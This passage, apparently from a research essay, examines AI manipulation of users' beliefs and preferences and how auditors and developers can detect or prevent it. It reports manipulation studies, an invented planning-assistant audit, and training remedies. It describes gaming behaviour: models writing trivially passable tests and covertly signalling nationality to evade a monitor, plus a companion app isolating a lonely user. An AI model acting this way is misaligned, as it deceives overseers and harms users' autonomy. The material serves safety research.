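| Topic | Model compared with one-sided cards | Explicit instructions to manipulate compared with the hidden goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investments | More effective on three of four measures | More effective only at strengthening existing views |
| Health supplements | Mixed: without the instructions, less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views | More effective at reversing views |

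On policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative responses, but there was no detectable difference in how many people changed. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the model's direction, so they may even have been counterproductive. Disparaging other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were correlated with more change. Because these are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons, a checker shouldn't draw strong conclusions about any one technique.

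The measure of change also counts people whom good arguments convinced, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy. The comparison group also read one-sided material, on cards, so the results show how much more effect a conversation had than the cards, not its total effect. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this may partly explain the model's weak results on that topic. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results in another.

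Shen and colleagues also found only a weak link between technique and effect. They asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some groups had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. They then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception to the transcripts. The scores had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but even the best explained only about a fifth of the variation between people.

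The detectors may still be good at recognizing tactics, which they were built to do. But a developer who reports that its model rarely uses manipulative language hasn't shown that the model rarely changes people, and a large change in belief doesn't show that the model did anything wrong.

A single persuasion score can also be misleading because a model's ranking depends on how persuasion is measured. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published automated methods and applied them to the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one method. The average rank correlation between the eight methods that gave reliable results was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, it was 0.00.

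Part of the disagreement came from models that refused to manipulate. One method asked models to argue for false claims, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, corrected the claim in 64% of its attempts, which lowered its score. When the researchers counted only the attempts in which it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling, rather than unable, to manipulate. Most of these methods used another language model as the person to persuade, so their results are weak evidence of how real people would respond. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a score is informative about its own setting but not about persuasiveness in general.

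### Whether the distinction is real

All of this assumes a real difference between manipulation and good counsel. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the ordinary distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will. His objection goes beyond the problems with the no-AI baseline.

People can easily predict roughly what others will do, but not the details. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't foresee each movement of his hand, but expects the coffee to reach his mouth. Byrnes thinks that we explain this by imagining a self inside him that wants the coffee, and that we treat this want as uncaused. To decide whether someone was manipulated, we then trace his action back to see whose will it started from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob.

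Everyone's desires have earlier causes. Hunger depends partly on a hormone released by an empty stomach, and ambitions depend on parents, friends and chance. An accurate account of Ahmed's behavior would never reach a point where outside causes stop and Ahmed begins. Byrnes adds that whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it.

This could be a serious problem for AI design, because as a system got better at predicting people, it would have less use for the idea of an uncaused will, and a rule against manipulation might constrain it less and less. Byrnes points out that people who become good at influencing others seldom think of themselves as manipulators, and call what they do inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI system that pursued its own goal while trying to respect social norms might gradually shift those norms toward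 the goal and regard this as helpful advice.

Byrnes also considers ways to avoid the problem. A system could supply information without caring what people end up wanting, but he thinks a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. Limiting a system's impact on people would restrict good advice along with bad. The system could also learn which kinds of interaction people consider acceptable, but he rejects this for the systems he works on because they could slowly change people's opinions about what is acceptable. As in Alice's case, the system could change the standard it is judged by, but here the standard belongs to a whole culture.

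John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a robust notion of non-manipulation probably does exist. He suggested that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and giving each to a part of the system. One part could often do its job better by taking over another part and changing what it was working on. If the parts did this all the time, the system could never solve complicated problems. Any working intelligence must therefore have some method of keeping its parts from manipulating one another, and different intelligences may arrive at the same method. Wentworth admitted that his argument doesn't show what that method is.

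Byrnes answered with the example of a wet wool sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. Only the dryer's highest setting would dry it in time, but that would shrink it. Working on the drying problem doesn't delete his wish to look nice, and he thought this was because minds don't contain a separate part that handles only drying. He compared planning to studying a large painting, where a person looks at one patch at a time but keeps the rest in mind. Wentworth objected that the drying problem would instead take attention away from the wish to look nice, and that people do get absorbed in a subtask and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said people notice the failure later and learn from it. For AI, he thought this suggested only the obvious plan of having the system keep its supervisor's preferences in mind.

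Wentworth's argument gives some reason to expect a useful concept, but perhaps not the one a checker needs. The parts of a mind serve a common purpose, which determines when one part has interfered with another. A person deciding what to want from life has no settled purpose that a checker could use in the same way.

Byrnes's argument doesn't defeat all the tests either. One test is whether a method of influence works equally well for false conclusions, and another is whether it stops working when people know about it. Both concern cause and effect, and neither requires an uncaused will, because some causes of belief depend on the facts and others don't. His objection is stronger for basic desires, where there may be no facts for the influence to depend on. It is stronger still if developers train a system to pass the tests, because the system may then learn forms of influence that the tests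 miss. Checking a particular system's past conduct is easier than designing a rule that will bind a far more capable system.

### A doctor, a tutor and a companion app

Suppose a doctor shows a smoker pictures of diseased lungs, and the smoker becomes frightened and wants to quit. A bored student comes to love mathematics because his tutor is enthusiastic about it. When a user complains about her friends, a companion app that earns money from the time people spend on it encourages her to see them less.

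| Test | Doctor's warning | Tutor | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it truthful? | Yes | Yes | Often, but one-sided |
| Is it open about aim and method? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Does it engage reasoning? | Yes, along with fear | Partly | Very little |
| Does it exploit a weakness? | No | No | Yes, loneliness |
| Did the person consent? | By seeking medical care | Perhaps only the parents did | To company, not to isolation |
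| Can the person reverse the change? | He can ignore the advice | She can give up the subject | Less easily as friends drift away |
| Would it work for the opposite conclusion? | Not if the doctor is honest | Probably | Yes |
| Does the influencer gain? | Little | Some, from further lessons | Yes |

The doctor passes easily. He relies on fear, and the patient may never forget the pictures, but the fear fits the danger and the patient can check the facts elsewhere. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a different kind of influence, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. That patient is responding to the doctor's displeasure rather than the drug's merits. Both kinds of influence could occur in the same visit, so a checker should assess each one separately.

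The tutor does less well in the table than most people would expect. She might have created a love of chess just as easily, she benefits from the result, and the student never asked to change. In the tutor's favor, the student can test the new interest by working on problems when the tutor isn't there. If the student still enjoys them, her interest doesn't depend only on the tutor's charm. But if the tutor had won her over by falsely telling her she was a genius, the interest might depend on that lie.

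The companion app does badly on nearly every test and also removes the evidence that could expose it. As the user sees less of her friends, fewer people can contradict the app and she has less to compare it with, so her contentment becomes harder to interpret. Individual messages may still look reasonable, because a friend may really have canceled twice, and a good adviser would sometimes tell her to keep away from someone.

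To distinguish good advice from advice that isolates the user, a checker can give the app matched descriptions of friends, some cruel or controlling and others kind but busy. An app that responds to the facts should be much more willing to recommend distance from the cruel or controlling friends. If it discourages both kinds of friendship about equally, its advice has little to do with how the friends behave.

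## A worked audit with numbers

The case and ratings in this section are invented. A company sells a planning assistant that suggests what people should schedule, drop or turn down each week, and discusses the choices with them. Its users rate it highly. An auditor wants to know whether the assistant gives them better weeks or has changed their idea of a good week.

The checker recruits 800 people and randomly gives half of them the assistant for three months. At the end, each person describes what they planned and finished in a recent week and how they spent their evenings. An editor rewrites the descriptions in one style and removes any sign of the assistant. Users and non-users then rate a random mix of weeks from both groups on a scale from 0 to 10. They don't rate their own week or know which group a week came from.

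| Average rating | Weeks with the assistant | Weeks without it |
|---|---|---|
| From users | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| From non-users | 5.5 | 6.0 |

In an ordinary satisfaction survey, each group would rate only its own kind of week. Users would average 7.8 and non-users 6.0, a gain of 1.8 points. The checker can use the other two averages, in which each group rates the other's weeks, to work out where that gain comes from.

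### Two ways to split the gain

Let A stand for the weeks with the assistant and N for the weeks without it. R_E is the average rating from users, who were exposed to the assistant, and R_U is the average from non-users. The checker can split the gain by the non-users' standard:

R_E(A) − R_U(N) = [R_U(A) − R_U(N)] + [R_E(A) − R_U(A)]

1.8 = −0.5 + 2.3

The first bracket compares the two kinds of week by one standard, and non-users think the assistant's weeks are half a point worse. The second compares the two groups' ratings of the same weeks, and has the same form as the distance D that Carroll and colleagues used for recommenders. Because the checker assigned people at random, the non-users' ratings show roughly how the users would have judged if they hadn't used the assistant.

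The checker can also split the gain by the users' standard:

R_E(A) − R_U(N) = [R_E(A) − R_E(N)] + [R_E(N) − R_U(N)]

1.8 = 2.8 + (−1.0)

By this standard, the assistant's weeks are 2.8 points better. The −1.0 appears because users rate an ordinary week lower than non-users do. Both equations are correct, but they give different answers about whether the assistant improved people's weeks because the two groups prefer different weeks. For example, the assistant's weeks might contain more finished work and fewer free evenings, which users now consider a good trade and non-users don't.

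Recruiting more people wouldn't settle the disagreement. If the gap between a non-user's two average ratings has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 400 non-users give a margin of error of about 0.25 on the average gap of −0.5. With 10,000 non-users and a similarly larger sample of weeks, the margin would shrink to 0.05. If there were as many users, the checker would be almost certain that non-users prefer the ordinary weeks and that users prefer the assistant's.

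Averaging the two splits looks like a fair compromise, and it gives a service gain of 1.15 and a standard gain of 0.65. But this assumes that each standard deserves half the weight. If the non-users' standard gets weight w, the service gain is

−0.5w + 2.8(1 − w) = 2.8 − 3.3w

This is positive when w is below about 0.85 and negative above that. The ratings don't include w. The checker could ask participants what w should be, but the assistant may have influenced the users' answer to that too.

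The checker has to choose a standard here only because the case, like Bob's, is normatively ambiguous. If non-users had rated the assistant's weeks 6.5 instead of 5.5, the service gain would have been 0.5 by their standard and 2.8 by the users'. The checker could then have reported an improvement without choosing a standard, although its size would still be in dispute.

### Dropout, contact and tailored weeks

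Before interpreting the four averages, the checker has to consider whether something other than the assistant's influence, such as dropout, produced them. Suppose 100 of the 400 users disliked the assistant and left, and the 7.8 comes from the 300 who stayed. If those who left would have given the assistant's weeks 4.2, the average for all 400 would be 6.9. The change in standard would then be 1.4 points instead of 2.3, and the other 0.9 would be due to dropout. Dropout also removes the weeks of people the assistant served badly. The checker should therefore ask everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant, for ratings and a description of their week. Having both groups rate a few sample weeks before the experiment would show whether those who left had different standards from the start.

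Contact between the groups can hide a change. Suppose a fifth of the non-users live or work with users and have fully adopted their standard. If the non-users' averages are 5.5 for the assistant's weeks and 6.0 for the ordinary weeks, the other four-fifths must have given them about 4.9 and 6.25. The assistant's weeks are then about 1.3 points worse by the standard of people it hadn't reached, compared with the 0.5-point difference in the non-users' averages.

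Contact between users and non-users can also change the weeks themselves. If the assistant encourages users to turn down meetings, their colleagues may have to do the work. This makes the non-users' weeks worse, so the assistant looks better by comparison. The checker can reduce both problems by assigning whole workplaces or households to one group or the other.

A tailored week may look worse to strangers than it was for the person who lived it. An assistant might schedule a nurse's exercise at four in the morning because she works nights, and raters who don't know about her shifts will think the plan is terrible. People fit their own plans to their lives too, so strangers may underrate both kinds of week, and only the difference affects the comparison. If they underrate the assistant's weeks by one point more than ordinary ones, the non-users' −0.5 should be +0.5. The checker could deal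 with this by having people rate the weeks of others with similar jobs and families.

### When the scale itself changes

Even with perfect data, an 8 from a user may not mean the same as an 8 from a non-user. Quality-of-life researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because people with life-threatening illnesses often report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) calls this phenomenon response shift and defines it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation caused by changes in their internal standards, values or idea of what quality of life is.

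These three kinds of change have their own names, and Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of each:

- **Recalibration** is a change in how someone uses the scale. A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and learns how bad pain can be. Afterwards he rates the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much the parts of a good life matter. After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, relationships may become more important to her than physical abilities.
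- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the word being rated means. After a depressive illness, someone may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having thought of it before as a physical matter.

A user of the planning assistant might recalibrate by reserving scores above 7 for weeks when everything went to plan. She would reprioritize if finished work came to matter more to her than free evenings, and reconceptualize if she began to count following the plan as part of what makes a week good. Recalibration changes only how she scores her weeks, while the other two change what she wants. Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences among the possible causes of response shift, so finding a response shift doesn't tell the checker whether the change was good.

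Simple generosity can't explain the four averages, because it would raise users' ratings of both kinds of week. Users rate the assistant's weeks 2.3 points higher than non-users do, but ordinary weeks 1.0 point lower. An uneven recalibration, which changes the gaps between scores, could explain this. Suppose non-users give every ordinary week 6, three-quarters of the assistant's weeks 7, and the rest 1. Users give 9.4 where non-users give 7, 5 where they give 6, and 3 where they give 1. These scores produce exactly the four averages in the table, even though the two groups agree about which weeks are better.

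To rule this out, the checker can show people two weeks at a time and ask which is better, because using the scale differently can't reverse that choice. In the recalibration example, both groups would choose the assistant's week three times out of four. If users chose it 72% of the time and non-users only 45%, the groups would disagree about which week is better.

The checker should also be suspicious of a change as large as 2.3 points. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, and 130 of them found response shift. Most of the median effects for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. If ratings of weeks have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about 0.4 to 0.6 points for recalibration and rarely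 more than 0.3 for the others. Illness and a persuasive assistant may have different effects, so this comparison can't show that 2.3 is wrong, but it is a reason to look for faults in the design first and to expect that a real audit will have to detect a much smaller change.

### Asking people to rate the past again

Health researchers often look for recalibration with a then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again from their present point of view. Vanier and colleagues trace the test to a 1979 study in which Howard and others examined a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the program, but said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the program had changed what participants counted as dogmatic, and proposed asking them afterwards how dogmatic they had been at the start.

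Suppose a user rated her week at 6 before she got the assistant and rates her current week at 8. In a then-test, she rates the earlier week again and now gives it 5. Her recorded gain is 2 points, but the then-test gives a gain of 3, and the drop from 6 to 5 is the estimated recalibration. The then-test judges both weeks by her later standard, as does the split that gave +2.8. This makes sense if she has only learned to use the scale better. If the assistant has changed what she wants, using the then-test favors her changed wishes without making that choice explicit.

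The then-test, in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment, also relies on memory. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, and then as they took the then-test. The test assumes that patients judge their present and past condition by the same standard when they rate both on the same day. But one woman rated her current quality of life 3 because she compared it with her life before cancer, then rated the weeks before radiotherapy 7 because she compared them with how she felt that day. Across all patients, the standard of comparison differed more often between the two ratings made on the last day (83 times) than between the ratings made before and after treatment (70 times).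 Only 60 of 162 then-test answers matched the original answer in both the period the patient had in mind and how they described their condition.

*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients after knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method exists for separating recalibration from faulty memory. The planning audit avoids much of this difficulty because people rate written descriptions of weeks and don't need to remember anything.

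### Anchoring vignettes

The written weeks in the audit resemble anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare answers from people who interpret the same question differently. Respondents rate each imaginary person on the scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences between their ratings show how differently they use the scale, and researchers can correct the self-ratings accordingly.

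The correction assumes that people rate the imaginary person by the standard they apply to themselves (response consistency) and that they all understand the description in the same way (vignette equivalence). The checker should find out why the ratings differ before applying the correction to the weeks in the audit. If users have come to care more about finished work, attributing the different ratings to how they use the scale would remove the change the checker is looking for.

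A safer use is to add a few weeks that hardly anyone would disagree about, such as a week in bed with flu and a week when everything went well. If users and non-users give these weeks the same scores, they are probably using the ends of the scale the same way. The checker would also need some undisputed weeks in the middle, because in the recalibration example the scale stretches most between 6 and 7.

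Repeated vignette ratings can be unstable even when nothing has systematically changed. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. Individual answers often changed considerably, but the averages mostly stayed about the same. Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might be unsuitable for studying response shift, at least in these patients and with the questionnaire they used. A randomized comparison group helps a planning audit because random fluctuations affect both groups and largely cancel out in the averages. But the checker learns very little about an individual user if her rating of a sample week moves from 5 to 8.

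In early trials of these vignettes, people also found it harder to identify with a patient whose problems they had never had. In the planning audit, non-users may rate a tightly scheduled week lower because they have never tried one. Their 5.5 would then partly reflect inexperience, and some of the difference between the groups would come from what users had learned.

### People who defend answers they didn't give

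The checker could ask users why they prefer the assistant's weeks. Good reasons might suggest that they had thought about the matter and changed their minds. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another, is a reason for caution.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two to reversed statements.

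Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of them had held clear opinions. The undetected reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the strongest possible answer. Hall and colleagues suggest the results may also reflect openness to change, and they don't conclude that such attitudes are unreal.

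A user's fluent explanation of why she values finished work therefore doesn't show that those reasons led her to value it. The same goes for non-users, who could probably give equally good reasons for keeping their evenings free. An assistant that keeps a summary of its users' goals could also get a goal wrong. If it tells a user that she had wanted to put work first when she had asked for more free time, she might accept the mistake and explain why it is right. Nobody in the Swedish study was using an assistant, so how often this would happen is unknown.

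Later studies found limits to the effect. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Unlike in Sweden, the altered answers also didn't change how people intended to vote. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another, possibly because the first used a paper trick that nobody would suspect, while the second used computers, which people were used to seeing malfunction. Users might likewise be quicker to question an assistant's summary than their own handwriting. The checker could ask people how confident they are in a view as well as why they hold it, and compare the assistant's summaries with what users originally wrote.

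### Choosing a verdict

Suppose the four averages hold up after all these checks, and the paired choices confirm that users and non-users prefer different weeks. The checker could still reach any of five verdicts: the assistant served its users, it harmed them, it changed their standard legitimately, it corrupted their standard, or the matter is undetermined. Some of these can be true together. For example, if users changed through manipulation but non-users also rated the assistant's weeks higher than ordinary ones, the checker should report that the assistant corrupted its users' standard but still served them.

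The checker can't decide this case from the ratings alone and needs to know how users came to judge as they do. The best evidence is in the users' conversations with the assistant. People who haven't seen the ratings should read a random sample of these conversations and apply the process tests for legitimate influence, such as truthfulness and openness. The following findings would lead to different verdicts.

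| What the conversations contain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Users asked at the start for help in putting work first, and the assistant gave it openly | Served, and standard changed legitimately |
| Users asked for free evenings. The assistant showed them accurate records of their time, and they decided that they would rather finish more work | Standard changed legitimately, and served by the new standard |
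| Users asked for free evenings. The assistant told them all that successful people don't need evenings off, and left their request out of its summaries | Standard corrupted, and harmed |
| The assistant made schedules and hardly discussed priorities | Undetermined |

In the second row, the checker has a good reason to use the +2.8, because users could examine the evidence and were free to reject it. The report should still mention that the assistant didn't deliver the free evenings they first asked for. In the third row, the users' approval can't count in the assistant's favor, so the checker uses the non-users' −0.5 instead. Calling this harm assumes that the non-users' low rating isn't just due to their inexperience. If it might be, the checker should report only that the assistant corrupted the standard.

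The last row is undetermined because living by the schedules may have changed the users. Someone who spends three months finishing her work on time may discover that she likes it, or may just get used to having no free evenings. The checker could repeat the experiment with a third group that receives the assistant's schedules but can't talk to it. If this group rated weeks as non-users do, the conversations would probably be responsible for the change. If it rated them as users do, living by the schedules would be enough to explain the change, and the checker would need to find out whether people who went back to planning their own weeks still preferred the assistant's.

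The sample might also be mixed. If the assistant pressured a third of its users and gave the rest accurate records, a single verdict for all 400 would be wrong for many of them. The checker could calculate separate averages for users the assistant pressured and those it didn't, but random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison between the two groups. The assistant may have pressured the people who were easiest to sway, or those who resisted its first suggestions.

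## Keeping the standard out of the system's reach

The planning assistant's auditor started work after people had used the assistant for three months. A developer can act earlier by changing what training rewards and by planning the release so that an independent standard is still available afterward.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

A developer can stop training from rewarding a system for changing people's preferences, even without being able to say which preferences people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate states", parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs.

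Their method scores each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. If a is the system's action, ā the default and Z the person's preferences, training maximizes

U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

The action's other effects still count. In Alice's case, suppose the default leaves her original preferences in place. Soothing her then scores 2 out of 10 and encouraging her scores 6, because the soothed Alice's rating of 9 is not counted.

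The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river and take the short path. If training scores the agent as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues count this as useful flexibility, but it would be less welcome in Bob's case. If the default is whatever Bob wants now, a system that converted him by accident would then serve the conspiracy theorist he had become.

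They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They tried three defaults: freezing users' preferences at the start, applying a simple rule for how tastes drift, and simulating the effect of random recommendations. All three slowed the change in preferences by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects on people are unlikely to be bad, which the researchers say seems hard to prove.

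It also requires a model of how people change. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity that training needs, because nobody can observe a person who received a recommendation but developed as if they hadn't, so the developer has to simulate that quantity. A poor simulation still removes the incentive as long as the default doesn't depend on the system's action, but the system may then serve preferences that the person doesn't have.

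### Rewarding one step at a time

A slow change in someone's preferences pays off for a system only if training credits its early actions with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step on

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. An assistant could still learn to plan for Alice's health, because an overseer would approve of sensible first steps, but it wouldn't learn that soothing her in May raises her ratings in August.

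In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, and part of its score depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so trivial that bad code could easily pass them. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher recorded score than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model received exactly the same rewards for each step, but its score for the code didn't count toward the step in which it wrote the tests, so it wasn't rewarded for making them easy.

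In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loans from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model signaled nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged this. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

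These results are encouraging, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, and no experiment included a person whose preferences could change. MONA also leaves an incentive to win over the overseer within a single step, as the paper's theorem shows. If the overseer is Alice, training can reward each flattering reply separately, and months of such replies may change her preferences even though training never rewarded that change. It is safer to choose an overseer who doesn't talk with the system over a long period.

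The overseer's approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's decisions on the rewritten applications, the trained model again learned to signal nationality. A company could make a similar mistake by giving its overseers figures on which replies kept users subscribed.

A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose merit the overseer can't see. The paper's example is a move in the board game Go by the program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, writing in early 2025, don't recommend MONA for the systems of that time. They present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

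### Ratings after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use outcomes in the rating, which MONA avoids. They point out that someone who rates an assistant right after a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In their method, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television a customer bought has the resolution she needed, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. Because the simulation doesn't rely on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

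The researchers trained shopping assistants with and without this hindsight, using a language model in place of human raters. They then tested the assistants with 200 people. Each person chatted with one assistant, decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

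| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are nearly the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Using hindsight corrected a serious error in this setting.

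It worked because the customers' requirements stayed the same. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as U(τ; θ), where τ is what happens and θ is what the user prefers. θ is the same before and after the conversation, so immediate and hindsight ratings differ only in what the rater believes about the world. A customer who needed an 8K television and got a 4K one is disappointed because she still wants 8K. If the assistant had persuaded her that resolution doesn't matter, she could look at the 4K picture and rate the assistant highly. Likewise, if Alice has been soothed, she may see a simulation of next year's diet and be happy with it.

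A rater who has never used the assistant would help here, but the developer would have to choose carefully what to show the rater. A simulation that ends with Alice's contentment could make soothing her look like a success. Reporting her diet and blood pressure instead gives the rater measures that the assistant can't improve by changing her mind.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object to feedback on outcomes because it can bring back the multi-step strategies that MONA removes. They would rather collect ratings in advance and deal with flattery by other means. The better method for a product depends on whether the greater danger is a misleading reply or a slow, multi-step strategy.

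### Setting aside something to compare with

Whatever the training method, the developer can preserve evidence of what people wanted before the system could influence them. The simplest way is to have each user record their wishes by answering neutral questions that the system didn't write. Alice's record would include her request for a better diet, her reasons for it and what she would accept as a good reason to change it. The record should also cover the methods the assistant may use, for example whether she minds if it tries to manage her moods.

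Serving a fixed record would risk lock-in, so people need a way to revise it. Alice could make changes on a page that the assistant can't see or edit, wait a week and then confirm them. For an important change, she might talk to her doctor or a friend first. The old version should stay on file with its date. The delay will sometimes be annoying, and a user whose situation has changed will get worse service for a week. A bad change of mind can also pass this procedure, which only ensures that the change lasts longer than one conversation and that Alice makes it outside the chat.

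Raters who haven't used the system are another safeguard, as in the planning audit, but a developer who wants them for years has to maintain the group. Suppose a company recruits 1,000 non-users and 5% of those remaining start using the product each month. After a year about 540 are left, and after two years about 290. Those who remain are probably unusual, since they may dislike technology or have little need for the product. The company would have to keep recruiting and compare each new group's ratings with the original group's on a fixed set of examples.

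Delayed ratings help when the assistant's influence on the user wears off. If a user rates a conversation 9 on the same day and 6 after two weeks away from the assistant, some of the first rating probably came from a passing mood. If she still gives it 9, the advice may have been good, or the assistant's influence on her may have lasted. Waiting also means that the developer gets feedback later and more users don't answer.

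A staggered release preserves a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the product. The developer could randomly divide workplaces into four groups and give them the assistant three months apart. For the first nine months, at least one group has no access, so the developer can compare people with and without the assistant on the same date. A news story or economic downturn that affects everyone then won't be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The developer has to set this up before the release because removing the assistant later may not undo its effects, just as turning off X's algorithm didn't return its users to their earlier state.

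The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so it would miss a change that takes two years. Withholding access from a small group for longer would help, but its members would lose any benefits of the product, and many could use a competitor's assistant instead.

### A second model that warns the user

Some protection can operate during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second language model that reads a conversation and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. This "warden" can't block or rewrite anything, so the decision stays with the user.

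In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, what files to share with a coding agent, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to choose the weaker job candidate. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, although the warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was monitoring. The warden reduced the success rate by 45 percentage points for investment but only 19 for hiring, and the hiring reduction was not statistically significant.

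The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, users with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the AI was supposed to help them reach. This drawback matters a great deal if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the study, a warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and lead users away from the right decision about 850 times. If both kinds of error were equally serious, the warden would be worthwhile only when about a fifth or more of conversations were manipulative. In practice, the errors differ in seriousness. In the file-sharing task, for example, some users just offered narrower access, which was a reasonable precaution.

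Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In the main comparison, the adversary's success rate fell from 34.7% without a warden to 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. A warden may remain useful, then, even when the system it watches is more capable. However, they measured whether people made a particular decision, so the study doesn't show whether a warden prevents a gradual change in what people want.

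A warden can also change people's preferences. In the investment task, it strengthened some users' existing wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated an honest adviser's interest in average returns as possible manipulation. Developers would need to test both the warden and the assistant for influence. They should also avoid using the warden's warnings as a training reward, because the assistant might learn to avoid warnings without becoming less manipulative, as happened with the training-data filter that Williams and colleagues tried.

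### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the total change that a system may cause. They call the limit bounded influence, and it appears to be what they later refer to as the agency constraint. It compares a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

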